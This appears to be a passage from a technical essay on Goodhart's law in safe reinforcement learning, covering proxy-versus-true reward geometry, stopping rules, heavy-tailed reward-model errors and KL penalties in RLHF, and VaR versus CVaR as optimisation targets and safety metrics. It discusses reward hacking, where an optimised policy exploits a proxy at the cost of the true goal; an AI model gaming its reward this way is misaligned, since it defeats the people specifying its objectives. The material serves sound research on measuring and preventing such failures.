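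Eventually the path meets a boundary and the optimiser cannot continue due east, so it follows the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the boundary runs 60 degrees south of east, each unit travelled adds 0.5 to the proxy but lowers the true reward by 0.26. If it runs 60 degrees north of east, the proxy gain is the same, but the true reward rises by 0.97 per unit.

A boundary therefore makes harm possible but not certain. The risk grows as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Later stretches point further away from the proxy's own direction, which makes it easier for them to point away from the true reward. A smaller angle between the two rewards reduces the risk.

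### How often does the true reward fall?

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial tasks: grids up to 14 squares wide, grids with a cliff, branching trees, and random tasks with up to 512 states. For each task they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing how strongly they regularised the policy towards randomness.

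In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure on the proxy increased. That figure depends on how the tasks and rewards were sampled, so it is not an estimate for real controllers. When the proxy was further from the true reward, the drop tended to be larger (correlation 0.29) and to start earlier. The number of states made no significant difference.

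Drops were slightly smaller at lower discount factors, but this effect accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation. It does not mean that discounting a safety cost is harmless, because both rewards in each experiment used the same discount factor.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most ψ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a move cannot reduce the true reward if the proxy gain per unit distance is at least sin ψ times the fastest possible rate. Below that threshold, the move would reduce some reward within angle ψ of the proxy, so optimisation stops.

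In the two-dimensional example, the rate drops from 1 to 0.5 at the wall, which is below sin 45° (0.71), so the optimiser stops there. It has to stop whichever way the wall slopes, because the engineer knows only the size of the angle, not its direction. When the path would have turned north, stopping gives up 0.97 of true reward per unit of distance.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10 per cent in the random tasks to 44 per cent in the cliff tasks. The losses varied widely. In the random tasks the median loss was only about 0.1 per cent, and in some cases stopping early increased the true reward.

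The guarantee holds only if ψ is a true upper bound on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The assumption of steepest ascent is less critical. If the proxy gain does not decline steadily, the rule may stop at a poor point, but it still prevents a drop in the true objective. The rule also requires visit frequencies, which an engineer can only estimate in a large task, and the estimates may be noisy and hard to obtain.

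Karwowski and colleagues also propose using the rule to decide when to measure the true reward, which is hard to obtain. Training continues on the proxy while the next move is safe under every reward within the angle. When the next move is no longer safe under all of them, the engineer measures the true reward, corrects the proxy and resumes training. If the measurements become accurate enough, this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward.

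### Does the geometry cover CVaR?

This account assumes that both objectives are linear in visit frequencies and share a discount factor. It can also cover objectives with different discount factors if the state includes the time step and every visit counts equally. An unsafe step at time t then has weight 1 in the total cost and γ^t in the discounted cost, so the two mean costs are two directions in the same polytope. When the same states are unsafe throughout a 1,000-step episode and γ is 0.99, the directions are about 63 degrees apart, although projecting them onto the polytope changes this angle.

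CVaR is harder to include because the frequencies alone do not determine it. In the earlier example with ten segments, identical frequencies were compatible with a CVaR_0.1 of either 10 or 100. Adding the cost so far to the state solves this, as in the exact method for static CVaR, and makes the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression linear in the frequencies for each fixed threshold. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over all thresholds, so it is concave in the frequencies.

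Because CVaR is concave when policies are mixed, a mixture of two policies can exceed a CVaR budget that each policy meets, which cannot happen with a budget on mean cost. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 20, and another has a cost of 100 in 2 per cent of episodes and zero otherwise. Both have a CVaR_0.1 of 20, which is within a budget of 25. A controller that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them has a CVaR_0.1 of 28, because its worst tenth of episodes is made up of the 1 per cent of all episodes that cost 100 and another 9 per cent that cost 20.

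Even so, the geometric account is partly right. Once a concave function starts to fall along a straight line, it keeps falling, so CVaR cannot improve and then worsen on a straight stretch of the path. The path has to bend first, but it can bend without meeting a boundary, because steady changes in a neural network's parameters seldom produce a straight line in visit frequencies. The curve from A to B bends along its whole length, and CVaR starts to worsen at x = 0.1.

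The stopping rule would need a stronger assumption for CVaR. Because CVaR's slope changes from one policy to another, it has no single best direction, and the engineer would need a bound on the angle at the start of every straight stretch.

An algorithm can still use the objective's slope at the current policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) draws on such a method for objectives that are general functions of visit frequencies. The algorithm estimates the current frequencies, uses the objective's slope at those frequencies as a temporary reward, updates the policy and repeats.

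### A proxy as true value plus error

A simpler model leaves out the path of optimisation and considers only the selection of high scores. Write

M = G + ξ,

where M is the proxy score, G is the true value and ξ is an error independent of G. The result of selecting candidates with high M depends on how likely very large errors are.

If G and ξ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected true value is half the proxy score. The top 1 per cent by proxy have an average score of 3.77 and an average true value of 1.88. In this mildest form of regressional Goodhart, the score overstates the true value, but stricter selection still raises the true value, which averages 2.80 in the top 0.01 per cent.

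To see the effect of other errors, suppose half of all candidate controllers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. An engineer keeps only those whose score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the share of good controllers among those kept for three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the error exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)².

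| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

With normal errors, stricter selection keeps helping, because a good controller needs a smaller error to pass and larger errors rapidly become rarer. With exponential errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor, so a good controller's advantage stays the same as selection gets stricter. With power-law errors, very large errors are only slightly rarer than large ones, so at a high threshold almost every controller that passes does so because of a large error, and the share of good ones falls back towards one half.

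*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves general results about the correlation between the proxy M and the true goal G among the top-scoring candidates. In "weak Goodhart", the correlation goes to zero and further selection is useless. In "strong Goodhart", it becomes negative and further selection does harm, which can happen when the error in M has a power-law tail thicker than that of G.

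They also suggest a rough limit on safe selection when errors may be heavy-tailed. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal over all candidates, keeping a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, an engineer can safely narrow the candidates only to about the top half, and with 0.99, to the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

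If the proxy's error depends on the true objective G, optimising the proxy harder can do unlimited harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is thickest where G is very low. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, it favours candidates with very low G, and the expected G of the selected candidates goes to minus infinity.

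The error in discounted cost partly fits this pattern, because it is far larger for policy B, which has the worse tail, than for policy A. However, the error cannot exceed 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode, so the harm cannot be infinite.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A common safeguard against over-optimisation is to penalise the policy for moving away from a trusted starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings, then train a language model to score well on it, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new model to its probability under the original.

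*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that penalising KL divergence from the original policy can fail completely as a safeguard. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward whose KL divergence from it is arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed here means that the probability of the reward exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

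The proof takes all outputs with a reward above t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, however large t is. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², and let c be 10. At t = 1,000, the probability of these outputs rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the KL divergence is about 0.08. At t = 1,000,000, the gain in reward is at least as large, but the divergence is only 0.00015. With an exponential tail, the divergence instead stays close to 10 however large t becomes.

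Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value of the outputs has a light tail, its average returns to the original level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The policy then has an enormous reward but is no more useful than the model it started from. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since under the theorem the policy loses all improvement but does not become worse than the original.

The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training could find others that have a higher KL divergence and improve the true value. A bounded reward function also prevents the problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the penalty increases the true value without limit.

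They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for high-scoring sequences and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model would almost never write it. Producing that sequence 1 per cent of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed, although no search can cover every possible text.

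### The trouble with independence

Errors in a proxy usually have causes that also affect the true value, so the convenient assumption that they are independent of it is often wrong. For example, a text that flatters its reader may score well because it is misleading. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems not to hold in practice, and show how easily the favourable result can fail without it.

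In Kwa and colleagues' example, the true value is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every true value, and its errors are never larger than in the independent case. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from candidates with true values between −1 and 1, because only those have errors. Kwa and colleagues say the expected true value tends to 0 as the score rises. It works out that the limit is 1, because within that range a candidate with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, the expected true value no longer grows indefinitely with the score.

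Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that strong optimisation of a reward model eventually lowers the true score. This should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence, with policies optimised for high error also acquiring features that lower the true score.

### Accurate models and poor policies

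The same kind of gap appears in model-based reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns a model that predicts how the robot will move and then plans with those predictions. The model is trained to predict the next step accurately, but the user cares about reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of HalfCheetah. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward. Accuracy on data that covered the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

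Another experiment tested whether a model could be made worse for control without becoming less accurate. It started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only the last layer, about 1 per cent of the parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. A small change to one prediction at a critical moment was enough to make the plan fail.

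That search was designed to produce low reward, but ordinary training could also reduce it. Lambert and colleagues trained 50 cart-pole models of each type and tested the controller after every pass through the data. With models that predict probabilities, reward and prediction error on held-out data both improved at first. Reward then declined while the error was still slowly falling after 500 passes, a pattern that matches Goodhart's law.

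One proposed remedy was to give more weight to predictions near an expert controller's path. This helped when data were scarce, but the results were more variable with larger datasets. It also requires a good path in advance, which is usually what the engineer is trying to find.

Developers normally check a learned reward model by its average error on test data, but the trained policy may visit very different states. Suppose a reward model is correct everywhere except in one corner of a room, where it overstates the reward by 100 per step. If one in 10,000 test states is in that corner, the average error is only 0.01, but a policy that stays in the corner has an error of 100 at every step.

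In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error–regret mismatch, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best policy. They prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. Penalties for moving away from a reference policy do not remove the problem in general. In the example, the developer would have to reduce the average error to 0.0001 to be sure that the error in the corner was at most 1 per step.

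A cost critic has the same weakness if it is accurate on its replay buffer but badly underestimates the cost of a route that rarely appears there.

### Penalties, capability and the breaking point

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which raises the probability ratios to a power and so penalises large ones more. In the power-law example, moving the extra probability further into the tail reduced the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.00015, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 4.6.

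Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. Their theorem covers a family of heavy tails that fall faster than any power law, so it does not cover the example. The limit prevents runaway proxy scores but does not guarantee any improvement in the true value.

One test of this idea used a small language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true score. Raising the proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign created heavy tails. This leaves the ranking of individual answers unchanged but gives rare high scores far more influence on the average. With a KL penalty, the true score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off. Two proxies that rank every output identically can therefore lead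 to very different policies, because training optimises the average reward.

Another approach is to limit the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information people can supply, some proxy leads to better results than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The paper calls this second result Goldilocks' law.

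A stopping rule and a limit on capability both require someone to know when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful. It cites work by Majka and El-Mhamdi that extends the analysis of tails beyond independent errors. In that work, optimisation remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. To check that condition, a developer would need to know the error's distribution, and therefore the true goal, which people cannot write down in full. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation as a matter of principle.

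That argument applies to the intended goal of a learned controller, but not to its evaluated objective. An engineer may be unable to predict when CVaR will start to rise, but can check whether it has by saving the policy at intervals during training and running each copy for a few hundred episodes.

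## Does CVaR stay a good measure once it is the target?

CVaR remains a more reliable measure than VaR when it is optimised, because an optimiser cannot lower it by pushing losses beyond a threshold. But a policy may do serious harm even if it is trained on the same CVaR used to judge it. CVaR_0.1 gives little weight to very rare disasters, and a count of unsafe steps does not record how bad each one was. Most of the theory comes from finance, where CVaR is usually called expected shortfall and regulators use such measures to set bank capital requirements.

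### Optimising under a slightly wrong model

Statisticians call a risk measure robust if a small error in the data or the model changes it only slightly. Some researchers had concluded that VaR was more robust than CVaR. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, object that such comparisons apply both measures to the same portfolio. In practice, banks arrange their portfolios to score well on whichever measure the regulator picks, so the two measures are applied to different portfolios.

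Their theory starts with an investor who models random losses as X, while the real losses follow Z. The investor chooses a position g, which determines how much of each possible loss to keep, and g_X is a best position under the model. Its perceived risk is ρ(g_X(X)), where ρ is VaR or CVaR, and its actual risk is ρ(g_X(Z)). The measure ρ is "robust against optimization" if, for at least one best position, the actual risk approaches the perceived risk as Z approaches X. For a robot, X would correspond to the simulator and Z to the place where it works.

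In one of their simulations, the investor assumes that losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The investor can pay to remove part of any loss, at a price per unit that rises in proportion to the size of the loss. The budget is half of what it would cost to remove all losses completely.

To minimise VaR_0.01, the investor should cap every loss below 4.605 at 0.772 and keep every larger loss in full. Under the model, exactly 1 per cent of losses exceed 4.605, so VaR_0.01 is 0.772. If the model's rate is off by 0.1 per cent and the true rate is 0.999, slightly more than 1 per cent of losses exceed 4.605, and VaR_0.01 jumps to 4.610, the same as with no protection.

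The investor minimises CVaR_0.025, which would be 4.69 without protection, by capping practically every loss at about 1.15. The formula leaves uncapped only losses above about 27, which have a probability of around one in a trillion under the model. The actual CVaR stays within 0.5 per cent of the perceived value as long as the true rate is within 50 per cent of the assumed one.

Embrechts and colleagues also estimated the rate from random samples, 10,000 times for each sample size. The gap between perceived and actual CVaR shrank with larger samples, but the gap for VaR did not.

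### Why VaR fails and CVaR passes

The jump in VaR also occurs outside this example. Losses in the worst fraction α have no effect on VaR_α, however large they are, so an optimiser lets them grow as large as the constraints allow in order to reduce the others. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every optimal position for VaR has a jump in losses exactly at the threshold. If the model underestimates the probability of the tail even slightly, the actual VaR is one of the large losses.

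The same thing can happen with the costs of a robot's episodes. Suppose that an engineer trains on VaR_0.1 and compares two policies:

| Episodic cost | VaR_0.1 | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 80 per cent of episodes, 40 in the rest | 40 | 40 |
| 20 in 90 per cent of episodes, 400 in the rest | 20 | 400 |

The second policy halves VaR but makes the worst episodes ten times as costly. If bad episodes actually make up 10.1 per cent of the total, its VaR_0.1 rises from 20 to 400. Its CVaR_0.1 is 400 in both cases, so an engineer who looked at CVaR would have seen the problem from the start.

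The proof that CVaR is robust against optimisation requires prices to vary continuously and the limits on the investor's positions to grow no faster than a power of the loss. It also requires X and Z to be close in the size of their losses as well as in the probabilities. This last condition matters because a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000,000 hardly changes a distribution but can add 10,000 to CVaR_0.1. Embrechts and colleagues warn that if losses may have an infinite mean, minimising CVaR from historical data can be as problematic as minimising VaR.

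They say that a good measure must be robust against optimisation, but that this robustness is generally not enough. A continuous function can still be very steep, so a small model error could change CVaR a lot.

An investor could also add a safety margin by minimising the worst VaR over all losses within a distance ε of the model. In a special case that Embrechts and colleagues solve, this makes VaR robust, but the best position still has a large loss with a small probability, because the optimiser only moves the jump further out by ε.

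### A second Goodhart's law

In the lecture *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, Wang (2021) summarised these results as a "second Goodhart's law": every risk measure stops being good once it becomes a regulatory target, but "some risk measures, VaR in particular, are much worse than the others".

His main example is the Swiss bank UBS before the financial crisis. One of its groups dealt in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bundles of loans divided into layers of different risk. In 2006 the group noticed that the bank's risk systems treated the top-rated layers as almost riskless, although they paid more than riskless investments, so it kept them instead of selling them. Between February 2006 and September 2007, UBS increased its holdings of top-rated CDOs more than tenfold, and many other large banks did much the same.

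The case fits the theory because the banks accumulated large losses of supposedly tiny probability. It is weaker evidence that CVaR would have prevented them, because CVaR includes the tail but relies on the model for the tail's probability. If a model gives a loss of 1,000 a probability of one in 100,000 when the true probability is one in 100, the loss adds only 0.4 to the CVaR_0.025 calculated from the model, but 400 to the actual one. The banks also had other reasons to hold these securities, including rules that let them set aside less capital for top-rated assets.

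Economists had applied Goodhart's law to risk models well before this. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, stated as a corollary that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". He argues that using risk models changes the market they describe, whereas in Embrechts and colleagues the investor's choices do not affect the distribution of losses. During the Russian crisis of 1998, rising volatility pushed many banks over similar risk limits at once. They sold the same kinds of assets, which made prices swing further and buyers harder to find. Models fitted to calm periods had given little warning.

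Replacing VaR with CVaR would not stop banks from reacting alike to a shared limit. In *Perceived and actual risk* (2022), Daníelsson describes the risk that models predict as negatively correlated with the underlying risk.

### CVaR as a limit

Safe reinforcement learning would normally use CVaR as a constraint instead of the objective. Wang leaves the use of risk measures as constraints to further work. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) had already shown that a CVaR limit can be useless against a trader who is nearly indifferent to extreme losses. This indifference can be rational, because a trader who ruins a bank loses only a job and perhaps a reputation.

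Armstrong and Brigo consider a loss that becomes rarer and larger at the same time. Suppose a trader sells insurance that pays 2.5/p if an event of probability p happens. The expected payout is always 2.5, and the contract's CVaR_0.1 is 25 for any p up to 0.1. If the trader's displeasure grows with the square root of the loss, the expected displeasure is √(2.5p), which falls towards zero as p does. In many standard market models, including the Black–Scholes model of option prices, the price of such insurance rises without limit relative to its expected payout as the insured events become more extreme. The trader can therefore collect any amount of money while staying within the CVaR limit. Armstrong and Brigo prove that the CVaR constraint does not change the best achievable utility.

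This theorem does not apply to the goal task, because an episode cannot cost more than 1,000 and the simulator does not give ever higher rewards for ever rarer disasters. But a robot that maximises reward can still distribute its cost in any way that meets the limit. CVaR_0.1 is 25 whether every episode in the worst tenth costs 25 or one episode in 400 costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. The optimiser will select whichever pattern earns more reward.

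Armstrong and Brigo suggest a constraint that weights larger losses more than proportionally, for example by raising each loss to a power above 1. They prove that this does restrain a trader with limited liability, provided insurance prices do not rise too steeply towards the worst outcomes. For the robot, squaring the cost distinguishes the two patterns. If the other 90 per cent of episodes have zero cost, the mean of C² is 62.5 when the worst tenth cost 25 each, but 2,500 when one episode in 400 costs 1,000.

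### Choosing α

CVaR tracks the intended goal poorly if α does not match how often the feared event occurs. Daníelsson criticizes the bank regulations of the time for this kind of mismatch, since they used VaR_0.01 for trading losses. A bank should expect losses beyond that threshold on about 2.5 trading days a year, but a banking system collapses so rarely that one can learn little about it from those days. He wonders whether regulators chose this level because anything more extreme seemed too hard to model.

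An α of 0.1 raises the same issue for a robot. If the robot runs 1,000 episodes a day, the worst tenth includes 100 episodes every day. A disaster that occurs once in 100 days affects one episode in 100,000. At the maximum cost of 1,000, it adds at most 0.1 to CVaR_0.1, so a budget of 25 would hardly constrain such disasters.

A designer could set α to about the frequency of the rarest event the limit is meant to control, but a small α leaves little data in the tail. A compromise is to limit CVaR at several values of α. The policy that costs 1,000 in one episode out of 400 has a CVaR_0.01 of 250, so a second limit of 100 at that level would rule it out. No formula determines the right limits, because they depend on how much ordinary performance people would give up to avoid a rare disaster.

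### What the cost function counts

No choice of α helps if the cost leaves out the harm. Suppose a robot in the goal task, where every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, takes 20 steps to cross a hazard and then learns to cross it at twice the speed, in 10 steps. If all its costs come from such crossings, its episodic costs halve, and so do its mean cost and its CVaR at every α. Both the surrogate and the evaluated objective would improve. But the robot's kinetic energy is four times as high, so if the hazard stands for a person, the faster robot is probably more dangerous.

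A better cost function could grade each contact by its force or by the injury it is likely to cause. The designer would then have to decide how many light bumps are as bad as one broken bone, since the episodic cost adds them together. Grading also widens the range of possible costs. If a serious collision has a cost of 10,000 instead of 1, a small error in its estimated probability has a much larger effect on CVaR, so the designer would need to know more about rare events.

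### From portfolios to controllers

The comparison of the two policies trained on VaR applies to any kind of cost, because it depends only on the distribution. For CVaR, bounded episodic costs allow a stronger statement than continuity. Suppose that, for a given policy, the simulator and the real environment differ by at most δ in the probability of any set of episodes. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the term (C − η)^+ lies between 0 and 1,000 for every relevant η, so its mean differs by at most 1,000δ. The two CVaRs therefore differ by at most

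1,000δ/α.

With δ = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the difference is at most 10. This bound holds for every policy, including one an optimiser has selected, provided the costs are recorded in the same way. VaR has no such bound, since a change of 0.1 percentage points moved it by 380 in the earlier example.

In sequential control, small errors accumulate. If the simulator's probabilities for the next state can be wrong by ε at each step, the probabilities of whole 1,000-step episodes can be wrong by up to 1,000ε. Guaranteeing a δ of 0.001 would require an ε of at most one in a million, which engineers are unlikely to establish for a real robot. Actual errors may partly cancel or have no effect on cost, but the bound is not evidence that they do.

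The theorems of Embrechts and colleagues do not apply directly to learned control. They concern an investor who can choose how much of each loss to keep, at known prices, when the choice does not affect the losses. The theory extends to trading over time if the position is a function of an outside source of randomness. A robot's actions, however, partly determine which situations it meets next, and it can choose only among behaviours that its network can represent and its motors can carry out. The theorems therefore do not establish that training a neural network on VaR must produce a jump at the threshold, or that a policy trained on CVaR will keep its CVaR when deployed. None of these finance papers tests a learned controller.

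Daníelsson's argument could apply to robots that work among people, although his evidence comes only from markets. Unlike the hazards in the goal task, people can respond to the policy. If they learn that a robot always stops for them, they might walk in front of it more often, which would raise the cost of its worst episodes without any change in the policy. Engineers could not detect this effect in a simulator with fixed human behaviour, however many episodes they ran.

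## How should the safety of a learned policy be measured?

Engineers should write down the evaluated objective before training, compute it from complete episodes, and base the final result on episodes they did not use to choose the policy. The number of test episodes limits what they can conclude. A hundred episodes give a rough estimate of CVaR_0.1 but almost no evidence about disasters that happen once in a thousand runs. The same limit applies to language models, whose developers now use statistical methods to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

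### Setting the objective before training

To complete the objective "CVaR_0.1 of at most 25", an engineer also has to specify the minimum return, the range of layouts, the length and number of test episodes, and whether the robot samples its actions from the policy or always takes the average action. Any of these choices can change the result, and an engineer who makes them after seeing some results may pick the ones under which the policy does best.

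A safety measure also needs a rule for episodes that end early. Tetteh and Fleming add up cost until the episode ends. If falling over ends the episode, a hopping robot that falls after 50 steps has a cost of at most 50, however dangerous the fall. Requiring a minimum return or adding a fixed cost for falling would usually catch such a policy.

The engineer then runs the finished policy for complete episodes and adds up the costs without a discount, since harm late in an episode is as bad as harm at the start. The costs of individual steps are worth saving along with the totals, because anyone can use them to compute CVaR at another α or discounted cost at any γ. For 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, this means storing only 100,000 numbers.

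### Reporting cost with return

A robot that parks in a clear spot and stays there may have a cost of zero, so a policy's cost means little without its return. Tetteh and Fleming compare tail costs only between policies with similar returns on the same task. An engineer could also score a motionless robot on the same layouts to see how much safety a policy can get by doing nothing.

The mean and CVaR should be reported together because one can rise while the other falls. A plot of all the episode costs shows details that both omit, such as whether a high CVaR comes from ten bad episodes or a single disastrous one. A policy's high returns and low costs can also come from different episodes, so Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting how often episodes are safe and what return the safe episodes earn.

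Even the full distribution of total costs doesn't show how the cost built up within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths through a forbidden zone that have similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is eight on one and three on the other. They propose reporting the longest run as a share of episode length, mainly to track safety during training, and argue that one long violation does more harm than a few brief ones. That seems right for a robot leaning on someone, but less so for one that causes a new collision each time it enters the zone. The per-step records would allow either calculation.

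### Does the surrogate still track CVaR?

To detect divergence, an engineer can run the policies saved during training on the same few hundred layouts and plot three quantities against training time: the discounted cost the critic predicts, the discounted cost the robot incurs, and the undiscounted CVaR_0.1. If the first two differ, the critic is inaccurate. If the measured discounted cost keeps falling while CVaR_0.1 rises, the problem is the training objective, and a better critic would not help.

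A rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate and the evaluated objective agree on the order of the saved policies. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the six policies tabulated earlier on the curve from A to B, the rank correlation between discounted mean cost and undiscounted CVaR_0.1 is −0.90. In a real training run, the correlation over all saved policies can be misleadingly high because early training often improves both measures. The engineer should therefore also compute it for the most recent policies alone.

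If the rankings differ, recomputing the costs at other values of γ and α helps locate the cause and needs no new episodes. A reversal as γ rises towards 1 suggests that the timing of costs matters, while a reversal as α falls suggests that the spread between episodes matters. The engineer should vary γ and α together as well as separately, because changing only one of them does not reverse the ranking of routes A and B. This check compares only existing policies, and training with a different γ might produce others.

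### How much can a hundred episodes show?

CVaR_0.1 estimated from 100 episodes is the average cost of the ten costliest. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of never occurring in those 100 episodes. Suppose the disaster costs 1,000 and every other episode costs nothing. The true CVaR_0.1 is then 10, but the estimate is 0 about nine times out of ten and at least 100 otherwise, so it is never close to the true value.

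After n episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a policy completes n independent test episodes without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. A policy that failed more often than this limit would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing every episode without failure. After 100 episodes without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

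For a robot that runs 1,000 episodes a day, a limit of 0.1 per cent still allows an average of one disaster a day. The calculation also assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will meet in use.

### A confidence interval for CVaR

When the tail contains enough episodes, an engineer can attach an approximate interval to the CVaR estimate. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a small error in VaR has no first-order effect, so the standard error is approximately

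SD[(C − VaR_α)^+] / (α√n),

where SD is the standard deviation over all n episodes, most of which have an excess of zero.

Suppose the ten costliest of 100 episodes cost 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 150, and the next costliest costs 50. CVaR_0.1 is then 105. The excesses over 50 have a standard deviation of 18.8 across the 100 episodes, so the standard error is 18.8/(0.1 × 10) = 18.8. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 68 to 142. Narrowing it to ±10 would take around 1,400 episodes.

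Another hundred episodes from the same policy might easily include six or fourteen as bad as the ten worst here. Treating those ten as an ordinary sample of ten ignores this variation and wrongly gives a standard error of 9.6 and an interval half as wide.

The interval is rough with only ten episodes in the tail, and it reflects only the costs that occurred. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give an upper bound that allows for unseen disasters. If no episode can cost more than b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

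CVaR_α(C) ≤ (1 − ε/α) × (sample CVaR at level α − ε) + (ε/α) × b, where ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound is in effect calculated as if a share ε of all episodes had the maximum possible cost, b. If ε is at least α, those episodes could fill the whole tail, so the bound is b. With 100 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.122, which exceeds the α of 0.1. Even if all 100 episodes were clean, the bound would therefore show only that CVaR_0.1 cannot exceed 1,000, the maximum possible cost.

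When a policy has no recorded unsafe steps, a more specific argument gives a tighter bound. If p is the upper limit on the probability of any cost, CVaR_0.1 is at most 1,000p/0.1. The table compares the two bounds for such a policy.

| Clean episodes | Upper limit on failure probability | CVaR_0.1 bound from that limit | Pariente and Indelman's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 | 1,000 |
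| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 387 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 223 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 122 |

About 1,200 clean episodes are enough to show that CVaR_0.1 is within a budget of 25. The general bound would require about 240,000 because it has to hold for every cost distribution. For most policies, an engineer will have to rely on the approximate interval and separately state the rarest disaster the test could have detected.

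These calculations all assume that the number of episodes is fixed in advance. If an engineer keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it looks good, an ordinary 95 per cent interval will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, because each check is another chance to get a lucky result. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) constructs CVaR intervals that remain valid however often the engineer checks. For each candidate value of CVaR, the method measures how far the observed data are from the nearest distribution with that value, and keeps the candidates for which this distance is small enough.

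### Test episodes and training runs

More test episodes reduce the uncertainty about one policy, but the same algorithm can produce a very different policy when trained from another random seed. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, SAC-Lagrangian had an average CVaR_0.1 of 597 on HalfCheetah over three runs, with a standard deviation of 425. Since no episode can cost more than 1,000, one run must have had a tail cost near zero and the other two about 780 or more, so the average isn't close to any of them. A standard 95 per cent interval for the average would extend about 1,300 either side of it, beyond the whole range of possible values.

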